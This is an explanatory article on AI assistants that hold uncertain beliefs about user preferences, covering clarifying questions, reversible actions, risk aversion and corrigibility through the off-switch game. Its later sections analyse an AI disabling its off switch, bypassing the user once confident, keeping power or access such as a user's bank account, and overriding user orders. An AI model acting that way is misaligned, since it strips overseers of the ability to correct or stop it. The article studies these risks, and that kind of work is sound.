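# AI assistants that are cautious when unsure what their users want: safety, robustness and commercial value

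## What does it mean for an AI to be uncertain about what its user wants?

An AI assistant is a program that carries out requests for a person, such as answering questions, booking travel or controlling a house's lights and heating. It rarely knows exactly what that person wants. Preference uncertainty is this incomplete knowledge, which the system represents as several possible preferences with different probabilities. Researchers have worked on it since at least 2007, and some hope that an assistant that tracks this uncertainty will ask or wait when a more confident one would act.

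A user might type "book me a flight to Lisbon on Friday" and nothing more, when a ticket with two stops costs $140 and a direct one costs $390. The request is underspecified, meaning that it leaves out something the right choice depends on, in this case whether the user would rather save money or time. A close friend would probably know, but the assistant doesn't and still has to choose how to respond.

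### Preferences, reward functions and beliefs

A preference is a ranking of outcomes: this user would rather have the direct flight than the cheap one, or the other way round. A reward function puts numbers on such rankings. It is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is for the user. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use one simple enough to write out. Each flight has four features, each user has a weight for every feature, and the value of a flight is the weighted sum:

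value = w₁ × departure time + w₂ × duration + w₃ × stops + w₄ × price

The weights can be −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A user with a weight of −1 on price and 0 on everything else wants only a low fare. With five possible weights for each of four features, there are 625 combinations, and the experiment has a simulated user for all but one of them. The task comes from *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), where the assistant had to work out the weights from what the user said.

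The assistant never sees the weights. What it can have is a belief: the probabilities it assigns to the possible reward functions, which it updates as evidence comes in. Shrink the candidates to two, a price-minded user and a direct-minded one, and give each a probability of 50%. The assistant then learns that on an earlier trip this user took a direct flight over a much cheaper one with stops. Suppose that a direct-minded person makes that choice nine times in ten, and a price-minded person two times in ten (an early meeting, say). Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the observed choice, then rescales so that the results add up to 1:

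P(direct-minded | choice) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82

A second choice of the same kind would take the figure to about 0.95.

To act on a belief, the assistant works out what each flight is worth under each reward function and weights those values by the probabilities. With some invented values, and a third flight added, the sums come out like this:

| Flight | Value if price-minded | Value if direct-minded | Expected value at 50/50 | Expected value after one observation |
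|---|---|---|---|---|
| $140, two stops | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| $230, one stop | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| $390, direct | 1 | 10 | 5.5 | 8.4 |

At 50/50, the system chooses the one-stop flight, although a system certain of either reward function would never choose it. This alone is a weak argument for using beliefs, because a system with a single fixed reward function, the average of the two, would also choose the one-stop flight. The last column shows how the two systems differ. Once the user reveals something about what they want, the system with beliefs updates them and changes its choice, while the system with the fixed average still chooses the one-stop flight.

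### Fixed objectives and uncertain ones

In his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, describes the usual way of building AI as the "standard model", in which people write down an objective and the machine pursues it. He argues that nobody can write down the objective completely outside artificial settings such as chess. He adds that a capable machine with a fixed objective has reason to resist interference, because interference would hinder the objective. In his alternative, unlike in the standard model, people give the machine information about their preferences while it is running.

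Russell set out that alternative in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* as three principles, meant to guide developers and not as rules to program in. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences as fully as it can. It starts out not knowing what those preferences are. Its evidence about them ultimately comes from what people do.

The mathematics is older than the book. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes an assistant that sees everything the user does but not the goal behind it, such as which dish a cook is making or which folder someone is looking for. The user and assistant take turns, and the assistant may choose to do nothing. Fern and colleagues presented a first version at a conference in 2007. By 2014 they had tested the approach in two game-like environments with human subjects and in a tool for finding folders on a computer,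 and it substantially reduced the user's effort in all three.

In that model, the user is only someone to observe and predict. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the human a second player. Both players receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn. Researchers now call this setting an assistance game. It also avoids a problem in earlier work, in which a machine copied the reward function it inferred from a person's behaviour. A robot that watched someone make coffee every morning would then try to get coffee for itself instead of helping the person make it. In a more recent example, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a robot helps to build a shape out of blocks and revises its belief about the intended shape after every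 human move.

### What ordinary training supplies instead

Developers use a different procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train the chatbots that people use. People compare pairs of responses and mark the better one in each pair. Developers use these judgements to train a reward model, a neural network that predicts how much people will like a response. They then train the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

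A standard reward model gives each response a single score, which doesn't show whether it is based on thousands of similar comparisons or none. *RewardUQ* (2026) proposes adding upper and lower bounds to the score. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the harm. A prompt asks for a brief, practical tip, and the assistant in training produces four responses. A concise and useful one scores 8. A long one full of bold type and buzzwords, unlike anything the reward model can judge well, scores 20. A common training method compares each score with the group's average, here 9, so it rates the good response slightly below average (−0.15) and the bad one far above it (+1.66). Training then pushes the assistant towards the long response, even though its score is the least reliable.

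One remedy is to replace the single score with a probability distribution over scores and to mark a response down when the distribution is wide, as *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) recommends. In the paper's example, eight of ten reward models rate a suspect response highly and two flag it. Averaging the scores mostly hides the two warnings, while taking the lowest score makes the result depend on a single model.

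But even a reward model with accurate error bars predicts what the people who supplied the comparisons would like, not what the current user wants. Those people disagree, and *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that standard methods combine their preferences using the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how many others it beats across all the ballots. A middling score can therefore mean that everyone finds a reply acceptable, or that half the raters love it and half hate it.

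The finished assistant may still not keep track of what a particular user wants. Qiu and colleagues tested this with their flights. Over five rounds, the assistant recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the user had chosen. A program that applied Bayes' rule exactly picked the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, compared with 33% for guessing. The language models did far worse, and most of them barely improved after the first round. Two of the researchers, van Steenkiste and Linzen, add in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (2026) that untrained models often use rules of thumb, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. The models tested, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini, are old by now, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current ones.

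With the right training, a language model can have something that qualifies as a belief about what its user wants. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, examined a small model that Qiu's group had trained to imitate the Bayesian Assistant. Its recommendations matched the Bayesian Assistant's 84% of the time. The researchers could recover roughly the right probabilities over the user's preferences from the activity of its middle layers, and altering that activity partly shifted the recommendations. A twin model trained on the users' true choices matched the Bayesian Assistant 69% of the time, and it held more information about the user than its recommendations used. So, at least in networks of this size, a model can have a belief without fully acting on it.

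### Missing knowledge and changeable wishes

An assistant can be uncertain about what its user wants for two reasons, which call for different behaviour. It may lack information that exists, as when a user always flies direct but nobody has told the assistant. Or the user's wishes may vary, with direct flights some weeks and cheap ones in others, for reasons the assistant has no access to. More evidence can reduce the first kind of uncertainty, which statisticians call epistemic, but does little to reduce the second, which they call aleatoric.

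Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, point out that the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty shifts once a system can talk to its user. A program that must answer at once cannot reduce the vagueness of a request, while an assistant that can ask a clarifying question may resolve it in one exchange. The boundary can also shift the other way, when an apparent lack of knowledge persists despite every attempt to fill it.

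A single uncertainty score doesn't show whether a system has seen too few of a user's choices or the user has varied tastes. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes two example users. One has perfectly consistent tastes but has made only three choices, and gets an uncertainty of 0.75. The other has made ten choices spread over five different kinds of taste, and gets 0.56. The system needs a few more observations of the first user, but the second may simply like variety.

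An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, work out the implications for a home assistant that acts without waiting for a command. Suppose it predicts with 80% probability that the user wants the lights dimmed. In one house, the prediction is based on the user's own record of dimming the lights on 32 of 40 evenings. In another, the user has just moved in, so the prediction is based on other households, of which four in five consistently dim their lights and the rest consistently don't. Asking the new user "Do you usually like the lights low in the evening?" would remove almost all the uncertainty. Asking the first user would add little, because the record already shows that the answer is "usually". The assistant should therefore dim the lights in the first house, since the user can undo this with a word, and ask or make a suggestion in the second. The household numbers are illustrative,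 and An and colleagues offer a proposal without an experiment, but the reasoning requires only Bayes' rule.

### What an uncertain assistant can do

Asking is the best-known cautious response, but an assistant has other options. It can suggest an action without carrying it out. It can wait, which makes sense when a sensor has briefly failed and the next reading will probably resolve the doubt. It can take an action the user can easily undo, such as holding a refundable ticket. Or it can do nothing, as in the model of Fern and colleagues. Some of these responses are forms of deference, which means leaving a decision to the user or accepting the user's correction.

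People seem to want different responses depending on how sure an assistant can be of their preferences. For *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) had three annotators read each of 500 dialogues, in five languages, and choose between replies. When the user had stated a preference and nothing contradicted it, annotators chose the reply that simply acted on it 90% of the time. When later remarks had put the preference in doubt, that fell to 8.5%. Most of the other choices split almost evenly between checking whether the old preference still held, asking for the missing information, and offering options without committing to one. However, the annotators were reading dialogues rather than trying to get something done, so they didn't have to spend time or effort answering questions.

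Eight language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, did not behave this way. When the preference was in doubt, 59% of their replies mainly acted on it anyway. The models were better at recognising a cautious reply than at writing one. They picked a suitable reply 82% of the time when given four options, but wrote one only 37% of the time.

Software can also be cautious without having any beliefs about its user, as when it demands confirmation before every purchase. Neither beliefs about the user nor caution makes the user better off if the software's questions aren't worth the time they take to answer.

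Advocates claim three benefits for assistants that act on beliefs over reward functions. The first is that they fit each user more closely as evidence builds up. The second is that they are conservative in unfamiliar situations, changing less of the world when they don't know what matters to people. The third is that they respond to correction, since a system that may be wrong about its objective has a reason to treat a correction as information. A possible fourth benefit, commercial advantage, is disputed. Russell expects economic incentives to favour strict standards, because one company's failure can damage a whole industry, but customers who tire of questions can switch to an assistant that asks fewer.

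## When does uncertainty change what the AI does?

The benefits that advocates claim all require the assistant to behave differently because it is uncertain, but uncertainty alone doesn't make it do so. An AI that maximises expected reward and has no way to learn more about what its user wants behaves exactly as if it were certain of the average reward function. The one-stop flight was an example of this.

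### Why uncertainty alone produces no caution

Let b(θ) be the probability that the assistant gives to a possible reward function θ, and let R(a, θ) be the reward of action a if θ is the true one. Then:

expected reward of a = Σ b(θ) R(a, θ) = R̄(a)

best action = argmax Σ b(θ) R(a, θ) = argmax R̄(a)

The sums run over the possible reward functions, and "argmax" picks the action with the highest value. The average reward function, R̄, is itself a reward function, so a system certain of R̄ would make the same choice.

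In the Lisbon flight example, the assistant's best guess at the flight the user wants is right with probability p. A non-refundable ticket is worth +10 to the user if it is the right one and −20 if it is the wrong one, so booking is worth 10p − 20(1 − p), or 30p − 20, on average. If the only alternative is to do nothing, worth 0, the assistant should book when p is above two-thirds. At p = 0.6 booking is worth −2 on average, so the assistant holds back, but a system certain that the ticket was worth −2 would appear just as cautious. At p = 0.7 the average is +1, so the assistant books, even though three users in ten end up with a ticket they can't use. A system certain that the ticket was worth +1 would book too.

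Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues prove in *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) that the result also holds for long sequences of actions. They train a neural network on examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind it. The network predicts a single reward for each situation, with no estimate of uncertainty, which is enough for an agent that will learn nothing further.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) spells out the assumption behind this argument, which is that the agent can never learn more about its reward function. That assumption fails for an assistant that can ask its user a question, or a robot whose owner can switch it off. Reversible actions matter for the same reason, since they leave the user time to object. Uncertainty can also change what a risk-averse system does, even if the system can't learn more, because it isn't trying to maximise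 average reward.

### What a question is worth

Decision theorists worked out in the 1960s how much a piece of information is worth to someone with a choice to make. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply their formula to assistants built on language models:

V(b) = max Σ b(θ) R(a, θ)

VoI(q) = Σ P(y | q) V(b_y) − V(b)

V(b) is the value the assistant can expect if it acts now, choosing the best action under its present belief b. To value a question q, the assistant considers each answer y the user might give, finds the expected value of the best action under the updated belief b_y, and averages these values over the answers. The value of information is this average minus V(b). The assistant should ask the question when the value of information exceeds c, the burden the question puts on the user.

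If a question takes no time or effort, its value can't be negative, because the assistant can still do what it had planned and changes course only if the answer makes another action look better. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) states formally that choosing an action separately after each answer does at least as well, on average, as choosing one action for all of them.

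Asking a question has no value if no answer would change what the assistant does. Asking "Window or aisle?" would teach the assistant about its user but wouldn't help it choose between two flights. If the record already shows that a user dims the lights on most evenings, asking about the habit is also useless, but asking what they want this time would settle the matter. For users who have no settled preference, An and colleagues suggest rotating among acceptable options or choosing the most reversible one.

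Many systems ask whatever question most reduces their uncertainty, even if the answer would not change what they do. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared this approach with their own system, REVOIR, which uses the value of information. In their tests, the assistant could question a simulated user before answering an ambiguous factual question, and a language model scored the answer from 0 to 1. With a small Llama model, the version that reduced uncertainty asked up to nine questions per conversation and never scored above 0.54, while REVOIR reached 0.55 with fewer than six. The saving in questions is a clearer result than the gain in score, which is tiny partly because the range of scores is so compressed. The same small model scored only 0.62 when it was shown the correct answer and restated it in its own words.

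### Ask, hold or book

Suppose the flight assistant has two more options. It can ask which flight the user wants and then buy the right ticket, for a total of 10 − c, where c is the penalty for asking. Or it can place a refundable hold on its best guess, which is worth 8 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong, for an average of 8p.

| p | Book | Hold | Value of information | Best action if c = 1 | Best action if c = 5 |
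|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −5.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | Ask | Ask |
| 0.70 | 1.0 | 5.6 | 4.4 | Ask | Hold |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 7.6 | 1.5 | Ask | Book |
| 0.98 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 0.6 | Book | Book |

With c = 1, asking is worth 9. The hold is never worth more than that, and booking is worth more only if p is above 29/30, or about 0.967. This threshold is so high because a wrong ticket leaves the user 30 points worse off than a right one. Even at p = 0.95, the one-in-twenty chance of a wrong ticket reduces the expected value of booking by 1.5 points, which is more than the 1 point lost by asking.

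With c = 5, asking is worth only 5. It is the best choice while p is below 0.625, where the hold's average of 8p reaches 5. From there to about 0.909 the assistant should place the hold, and above that it should book. The upper threshold does not depend on c. Compared with booking, the hold scores 2 points less when the guess is right and 20 more when it is wrong, so booking is better only when the odds that the guess is right are above ten to one.

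Without the hold, the assistant would ask when p is below 0.833 and book otherwise. So the hold replaces questions when p is between 0.625 and 0.833, and risky bookings when p is between 0.833 and 0.909. If c, the penalty for asking a question, is below about 2.7, the assistant never has reason to use the hold.

The thresholds also depend on the stakes. If the wrong ticket lost the user only 2 points instead of 20, then with c = 1 the assistant should book once p passed 0.917, and with c = 5 it should book at p = 0.6 without asking or holding. A rule such as "ask whenever confidence is below 90%" can't be right in all these cases. Dong and colleagues illustrate this with two guessing games that have the same penalty for each question but award 1 point for naming the right animal and 10 for naming the right disease. In the medical game, their system kept asking for several rounds after a system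 with a fixed confidence threshold had stopped.

### Keeping options open

A wrong hold is worth 0, rather than a loss, only because somebody notices the mistake in time. If the user never looked at the booking before the refund deadline, a wrong hold would be as bad as a wrong ticket, and giving up 2 points for flexibility would bring no benefit. The value of a reversible action therefore depends on later information as much as the value of a question does.

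*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* describes an agent that must act for a while without learning anything about the true reward function, and then learns all of it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has a theorem about a similar agent that has a fixed chance of learning it at every step. Until then, the agent's best behaviour is a compromise between earning reward averaged over the possible reward functions and staying in a position to do well under whichever one turns out to be true. The more likely the agent is to learn soon, the more the second aim matters.

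The theorem's term for the second aim is "power", which points to a risk. An assistant that wants to keep its own options open doesn't necessarily keep the user's open. It might put refundable holds on every flight to Lisbon, or keep access to the user's bank account in case it becomes useful.

In conversation, most replies are reversible, because a user who gets the wrong answer can say so. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues repeated their question-answering test with such corrections allowed. With the small Llama model, REVOIR asked fewer questions and relied on the user to object. It needed two to four questions and corrections in total, and its answers were about as good as before. Every other method needed more questions and corrections in total than in the first version. One of them, which kept asking until its uncertainty fell below a set level, reached 12 and still scored lower.

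### Risk aversion

A risk-averse assistant can be cautious even if it expects to learn nothing. In the earlier choice between booking and doing nothing, with p = 0.95, booking is worth 8.5 on average, so a system certain of the average reward function makes the booking. A system that judges each action by its worst outcome compares −20 with 0 and does nothing. Here the spread of possible rewards changes the decision, which it never does for a system that considers only the average. As a result, 19 users in 20 don't get a ticket they wanted. Less extreme rules give the worst case only some of the weight. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses risk-averse planning to keep a simulated robot away from terrain its designer never considered.

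### A calendar assistant from 1999

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft Outlook that made the same calculation. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the user or the software can take the next step. When the user opened an email, LookOut used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages to estimate the probability that they would want to schedule something. Based on this estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment for them to check.

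To choose between acting and doing nothing, LookOut needs two quantities: the harm of an unwanted action and the benefit of a wanted one. Acting is worthwhile above the probability

p* = harm / (harm + benefit)

For the flight, that is 20 / (20 + 10), the two-thirds found earlier. Asking annoys an uninterested user less than an unwanted appointment would, but it helps an interested user less than making the appointment straight away. This produces two thresholds. The assistant does nothing below the lower one, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one. Doing nothing is an option here because LookOut's user hasn't requested anything, whereas someone who types "book me a flight" certainly wants a flight.

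Horvitz also explains how the thresholds should change with the user's situation. An unwanted pop-up does more harm when the user is deep in other work, so the system should need a higher probability before it acts. If the user is in a hurry, a missed chance to help does more harm, and the threshold falls. A larger screen also lowers it, because an unwanted window covers less of what the user was looking at. Users could set the values or the thresholds themselves. LookOut timed its offers by the length of the email.

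Horvitz's principles also include "doing less" but doing it correctly, an option missing from the flight example. If LookOut couldn't work out the day and time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. A flight assistant could similarly show Friday's flights to Lisbon. He doesn't report whether any of this saved people time, so the paper provides stronger evidence that the calculation is practical than that it benefits users.

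### Language models as the source of the numbers

LookOut had to estimate one probability, and people supplied the values. An assistant that handles open-ended requests must also generate the possible intentions, their probabilities and the likely answers to each question it could ask. For the factual questions, REVOIR has a language model propose five possible intentions and score each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. The model then drafts five clarifying questions, predicts how a user with each intention would answer them, and estimates how much the answers would improve the final reply.

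REVOIR works fairly well. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested it on simulated cooking tasks, in which the user has unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied about half of these preferences, roughly as many as an assistant that always asked, with one-eleventh of the questions. When it could also see examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56–59%. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR.

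Dong and colleagues got good results, but their tests also show where the estimates fail. They tested their method on the two guessing games, online shopping and a version of the flight task used by Qiu's group. It equalled or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even after they tuned the alternatives by hand. In the guessing games with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it scored 5.01 against 3.65 when each question lost it 0.05 points. When each question lost it 0.20 points, it scored −0.96, while an assistant that never asked would have scored 0. A correct calculation would not, on average, score worse than never asking, so the model probably overestimated how much its questions would help. Its stated probabilities were fairly accurate for animals and less so for diseases.

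Errors of this kind matter because every threshold is a threshold on p. If the flight assistant puts p at 0.97 when the true figure is 0.85, then with c = 1 it books and earns 5.5 on average instead of the 9 it would get by asking. Both methods also look only one question ahead, so they can miss a pair of questions that are useful only together. Neither group measured c. Dong and colleagues apply a fixed penalty per question, while Nguyen-Hien and colleagues penalize words beyond a budget in one test and apply a tiny fixed penalty in the other. Someone still has to measure c before the formula can be used to decide when a question is worth asking.

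### When the answer may be wrong

So far the user's answer has always been correct, but people sometimes misread questions or click on the wrong thing. Suppose there are two possible flights, p is 0.7, and one answer in ten is wrong. If the user confirms the assistant's guess, Bayes' rule raises p to about 0.95 and the assistant should book. If the user names the other flight, the assistant should switch to it but can be only 79% sure, so it should place a hold instead of booking. These errors reduce the value of the question from 4.4 to about 2.3, so if asking lowers the payoff by 3, the question is no longer worth asking.

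An unreliable answer still can't have negative value if the assistant knows how unreliable it is, but it can if the assistant trusts it completely. With p = 0.95, booking at once is worth 8.5. Asking and then booking whatever the user says is right nine times in ten and is worth 7, so the user is worse off even with no penalty for asking. This is a case of misspecification, a flaw in the AI's assumptions, in this case about how people answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR with a simulated user who paid little attention, without telling the system, and it still performed reasonably well.

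### When the question is hard to judge

Assistants often ask what users want by proposing something, such as "Shall I book this one?" The user may turn down a good proposal because checking it takes too much effort. For example, a user might reject an itinerary that saves $200 by using another airport, to avoid looking up the train transfer time and the baggage rules. An assistant that concluded the user wasn't interested in saving money would be wrong.

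Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, build this difficulty into the assistant's model of the user:

P(accept) = σ(κ[ΔV − ρ g(d)])

ΔV is how much better the proposal is for the user than what they have now. The distance d measures how big a change it is, g(d) converts that into the effort of checking it, and ρ is how heavily that effort weighs on this user. The function σ converts the result into the probability that the user accepts, and κ sets how sharply the user responds to it. When the improvement balances the weighted effort, that probability is 50%. The assistant doesn't know ρ, so it has to learn the user's tolerance for big changes as well as their preferences.

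Very small proposals reveal little about ρ because anyone can check them, and neither do very large ones, because almost everyone rejects them. The most informative proposal lies in between, and Zhu and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the user will probably reject it. In their worked example, the user has a 50% chance of accepting a change of size 2, while the most informative change has a size of about 3 and only about a 17% chance of being accepted. An assistant that always proposes what the user is most likely to accept will therefore learn slowly what that user can handle.

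An experiment tested this idea with simulated users who had to get from a starting point to one of four goals within five proposals. When large changes were hard to judge, the planner that looked past the user's next response got 51.5% of users to the right goal, compared with 21.5% for a planner that learned about the same user but didn't look that far ahead. When large changes were easier to judge, the simpler planners did as well or better.

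A second test allowed only two proposals and rewarded the assistant for using the first to find out what the user wanted. The new planner always did so and succeeded 81.5% of the time. Another planner also looked two steps ahead but didn't account for how the user's first response would change its beliefs, so it never tried to find out and succeeded 55.5% of the time. The equivalence with average reward applied here too, because this planner could have learned something but planned as if it couldn't. The simulated users followed the formula that the planner assumed, which real people won't do, so the percentages are closer to a best case than to a forecast.

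## Why would an uncertain AI accept correction?

The most drastic way to correct an AI is to switch it off. An AI with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent this, but one that is uncertain about its objective can have a reason to allow it, since the person switching it off may know something it doesn't. Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. The best-known argument that uncertainty can make a system corrigible is in *The Off-Switch Game*, where Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce the problem to one decision by a robot and one by a human.

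### The off-switch game

The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. The human knows U, while the robot has only a belief about it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- Act at once, for instance after disabling its off switch. The payoff is U.
- Switch itself off. The payoff is 0.
- Propose the action and wait. The human either allows it, for a payoff of U, or switches the robot off, for a payoff of 0.

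As in any assistance game, both players receive the same payoff. The robot's incentive to wait, Δ, is the expected payoff from waiting minus the expected payoff from the better of the other two options:

Δ = E[π(U) U] − max{E[U], 0}

Here E means the average under the robot's belief, and π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U. A rational human allows every action that helps and stops every action that harms. Theorem 1 of the paper states that the incentive is then

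Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] P(U < 0)} ≥ 0

The brackets contain the average benefit the robot would lose by switching itself off and the harm it would risk by acting. Waiting avoids both losses, so it is never worse than either alternative, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action might help but might also harm.

The non-refundable ticket in the earlier example is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Buying it at once is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the assistant waits, a rational user approves the right ticket and stops the wrong one, so waiting is worth 7. The incentive to wait is therefore 7 − 1 = 6, which is the expected harm that the user's veto prevents. This is the value of the information in the user's yes or no. It is lower than the value of asking which flight the user wants, because a user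 who can only veto a wrong ticket still ends up without the right one.

### Humans who make mistakes

Now suppose that the user errs at random with probability e, whether the ticket is right or wrong:

value of waiting = 7(1 − e) − 6e = 7 − 13e

Waiting beats acting only while e is below 6/13, or about 46%. If the user decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth 0.5, half as much as acting, because the user approves half the good tickets and half the bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a switch pressed at random to lightning, since being struck gives the robot no information about whether its plan was good.

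Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and a toddler's decision to stop it would reveal almost nothing about the driving. The car therefore shouldn't give the child a way to turn it off.

People are also more likely to err when little is at stake. For a human of this kind, and a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the paper derives

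Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(correction)

The term π′(U) measures how steeply the human's willingness to allow an action rises with its value. The incentive to wait therefore grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's choices follow what is good for them. The subtracted term is the loss the robot would expect if the human corrected it at random.

Developers probably can't make every system safe just by making it doubt everything. In the paper's simulations, extra doubt made the robot wait more, but the human's payoff was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched the evidence. Too much uncertainty did more harm when the robot had more actions to choose from, because it could no longer tell which one to propose.

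These results assume particular shapes for the robot's belief and the human's errors. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, removed both assumptions. In their version, the human can be more prone to one kind of mistake than to the other. If the user rejects a right ticket with probability f and approves a wrong one with probability g, their formula gives

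value of waiting = 7(1 − f) − 6g

If a user approves everything (f = 0, g = 1), waiting is worth 1, the same as acting. Waiting is worth 4 if the user always approves right tickets and catches half the wrong ones. So the user's overall error rate isn't enough to predict whether an AI should wait, and a user who stops reading the proposals removes the AI's incentive to wait.

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object that this reanalysis treats an irrational human as someone who tries to minimise their own utility, which no real person does. The objection hardly matters when there are only two choices, because any mistake means choosing the worse one. Their stronger objection is that the robot in the reanalysis never learns anything about the human's preferences, so the model takes the robot's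 uncertainty as given. In their own version, the human sends the robot a set of choices and the robot forms its belief from them. The main result still holds in that version. If the human is fallible, the robot defers only if it is uncertain, and even then not always.

### What the result depends on

The incentive to wait disappears if the robot is certain, if the human's choices carry no information, or if the robot's goal differs from the human's. An assistant that earned a commission from the airline would treat a veto as a lost sale, no matter how unsure it was of the user's tastes.

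The game also has no penalty for waiting. Benavoli and colleagues show that if messages carry a penalty, a robot without uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational human. They conclude that people who want to stay in charge shouldn't penalise an AI for contacting them. That advice conflicts with the calculation in the previous section, where an assistant that ignored the burden of its questions would ask too many. A developer can reduce the conflict by making approvals quick, but they still take some of the user's time.

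### Fully updated deference

An AI that learns about its user becomes more confident, and its reason to defer shrinks. The table shows this for the ticket:

| Probability that the ticket is right | Act | Wait for a rational user | Incentive to wait | Error rate below which waiting is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 46% |
| 0.90 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
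| 1.00 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | None |

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned this into a general objection in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*. Suppose people tell an AI that it should let them shut it down because they know something about its objective that it doesn't. The AI would do better to keep running and learn what they know by observing them. Once it has learned everything it can, it has no reason to defer.

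Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. In their game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. With another source, the robot might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. Suppose the assistant could establish from the user's emails whether the ticket was right. Bypassing the user would then earn 7 on average, because the assistant would buy only right tickets. Waiting for a user who errs one time in ten would earn 5.7. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that an AI's deference depends on where else it can get information, as well as on how well its confidence matches the evidence.

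Defenders of the approach reply that this assistant does what the user wants. If an AI has learned someone's preferences, it serves them better by ignoring their mistakes, and deferring less does harm only if the AI is confident and wrong. Critics answer that people need the off switch in just that case. They want corrigibility to protect people when an AI fails to learn human values, but this kind of corrigibility lasts only if the learning succeeds.

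Scott Alexander's blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the critics' worry with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is unsure which colour that is and would welcome information about it, but it is certain that it should make paperclips, so its uncertainty gives it no reason to stop making them.

Observation has limits too, even when the person never makes a mistake. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* proves this for a robot that watches someone do a task whose goal it doesn't know. Suppose the person is building either a tower or a wall, and the robot gives each a probability of 50%. The tower has one best next move, and the wall has two, one of which is the same as the tower's. If the person makes the shared move, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the tower only to two-thirds.

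Such a ceiling keeps some of the uncertainty that deference depends on, but it also makes mistakes harder to correct. If the robot had started out 95% sure that the goal was the wall, it would still be about 90% sure after watching a perfect move towards the tower. The person would have to do something that made the goal clearer, or tell the robot what it was.

Fully updated deference limits what Theorem 1 can guarantee, but doesn't refute it. An assistant with a new user has a strong reason to accept correction, because it has a lot to learn that only the user can teach it. A far more capable system that had studied people closely might have almost no such reason, and an error in its beliefs would then be hard to fix.

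### Errors in the AI's assumptions

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step and can refuse it. The robot uses the orders to infer what the human wants. If its model of the human is correct, the best such robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and does better if the human sometimes gives bad orders. In simulations with ten possible actions, the robot obeyed less as it learned, to the human's benefit, until it followed only the orders that were best for the human.

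An assistant may wrongly override its user if its model of what users want leaves something out. For example, a flight assistant might consider only price and stops, and assume that everyone wants less of both. A user then orders a more expensive flight with more stops because it leaves from an airport near home. No weighting of price and stops can explain the order, so the assistant takes it for a mistake and books something else. In the simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and some left the human worse off than blind obedience would have. Robots that considered irrelevant extra features erred towards obedience and still outperformed a blindly obedient robot.

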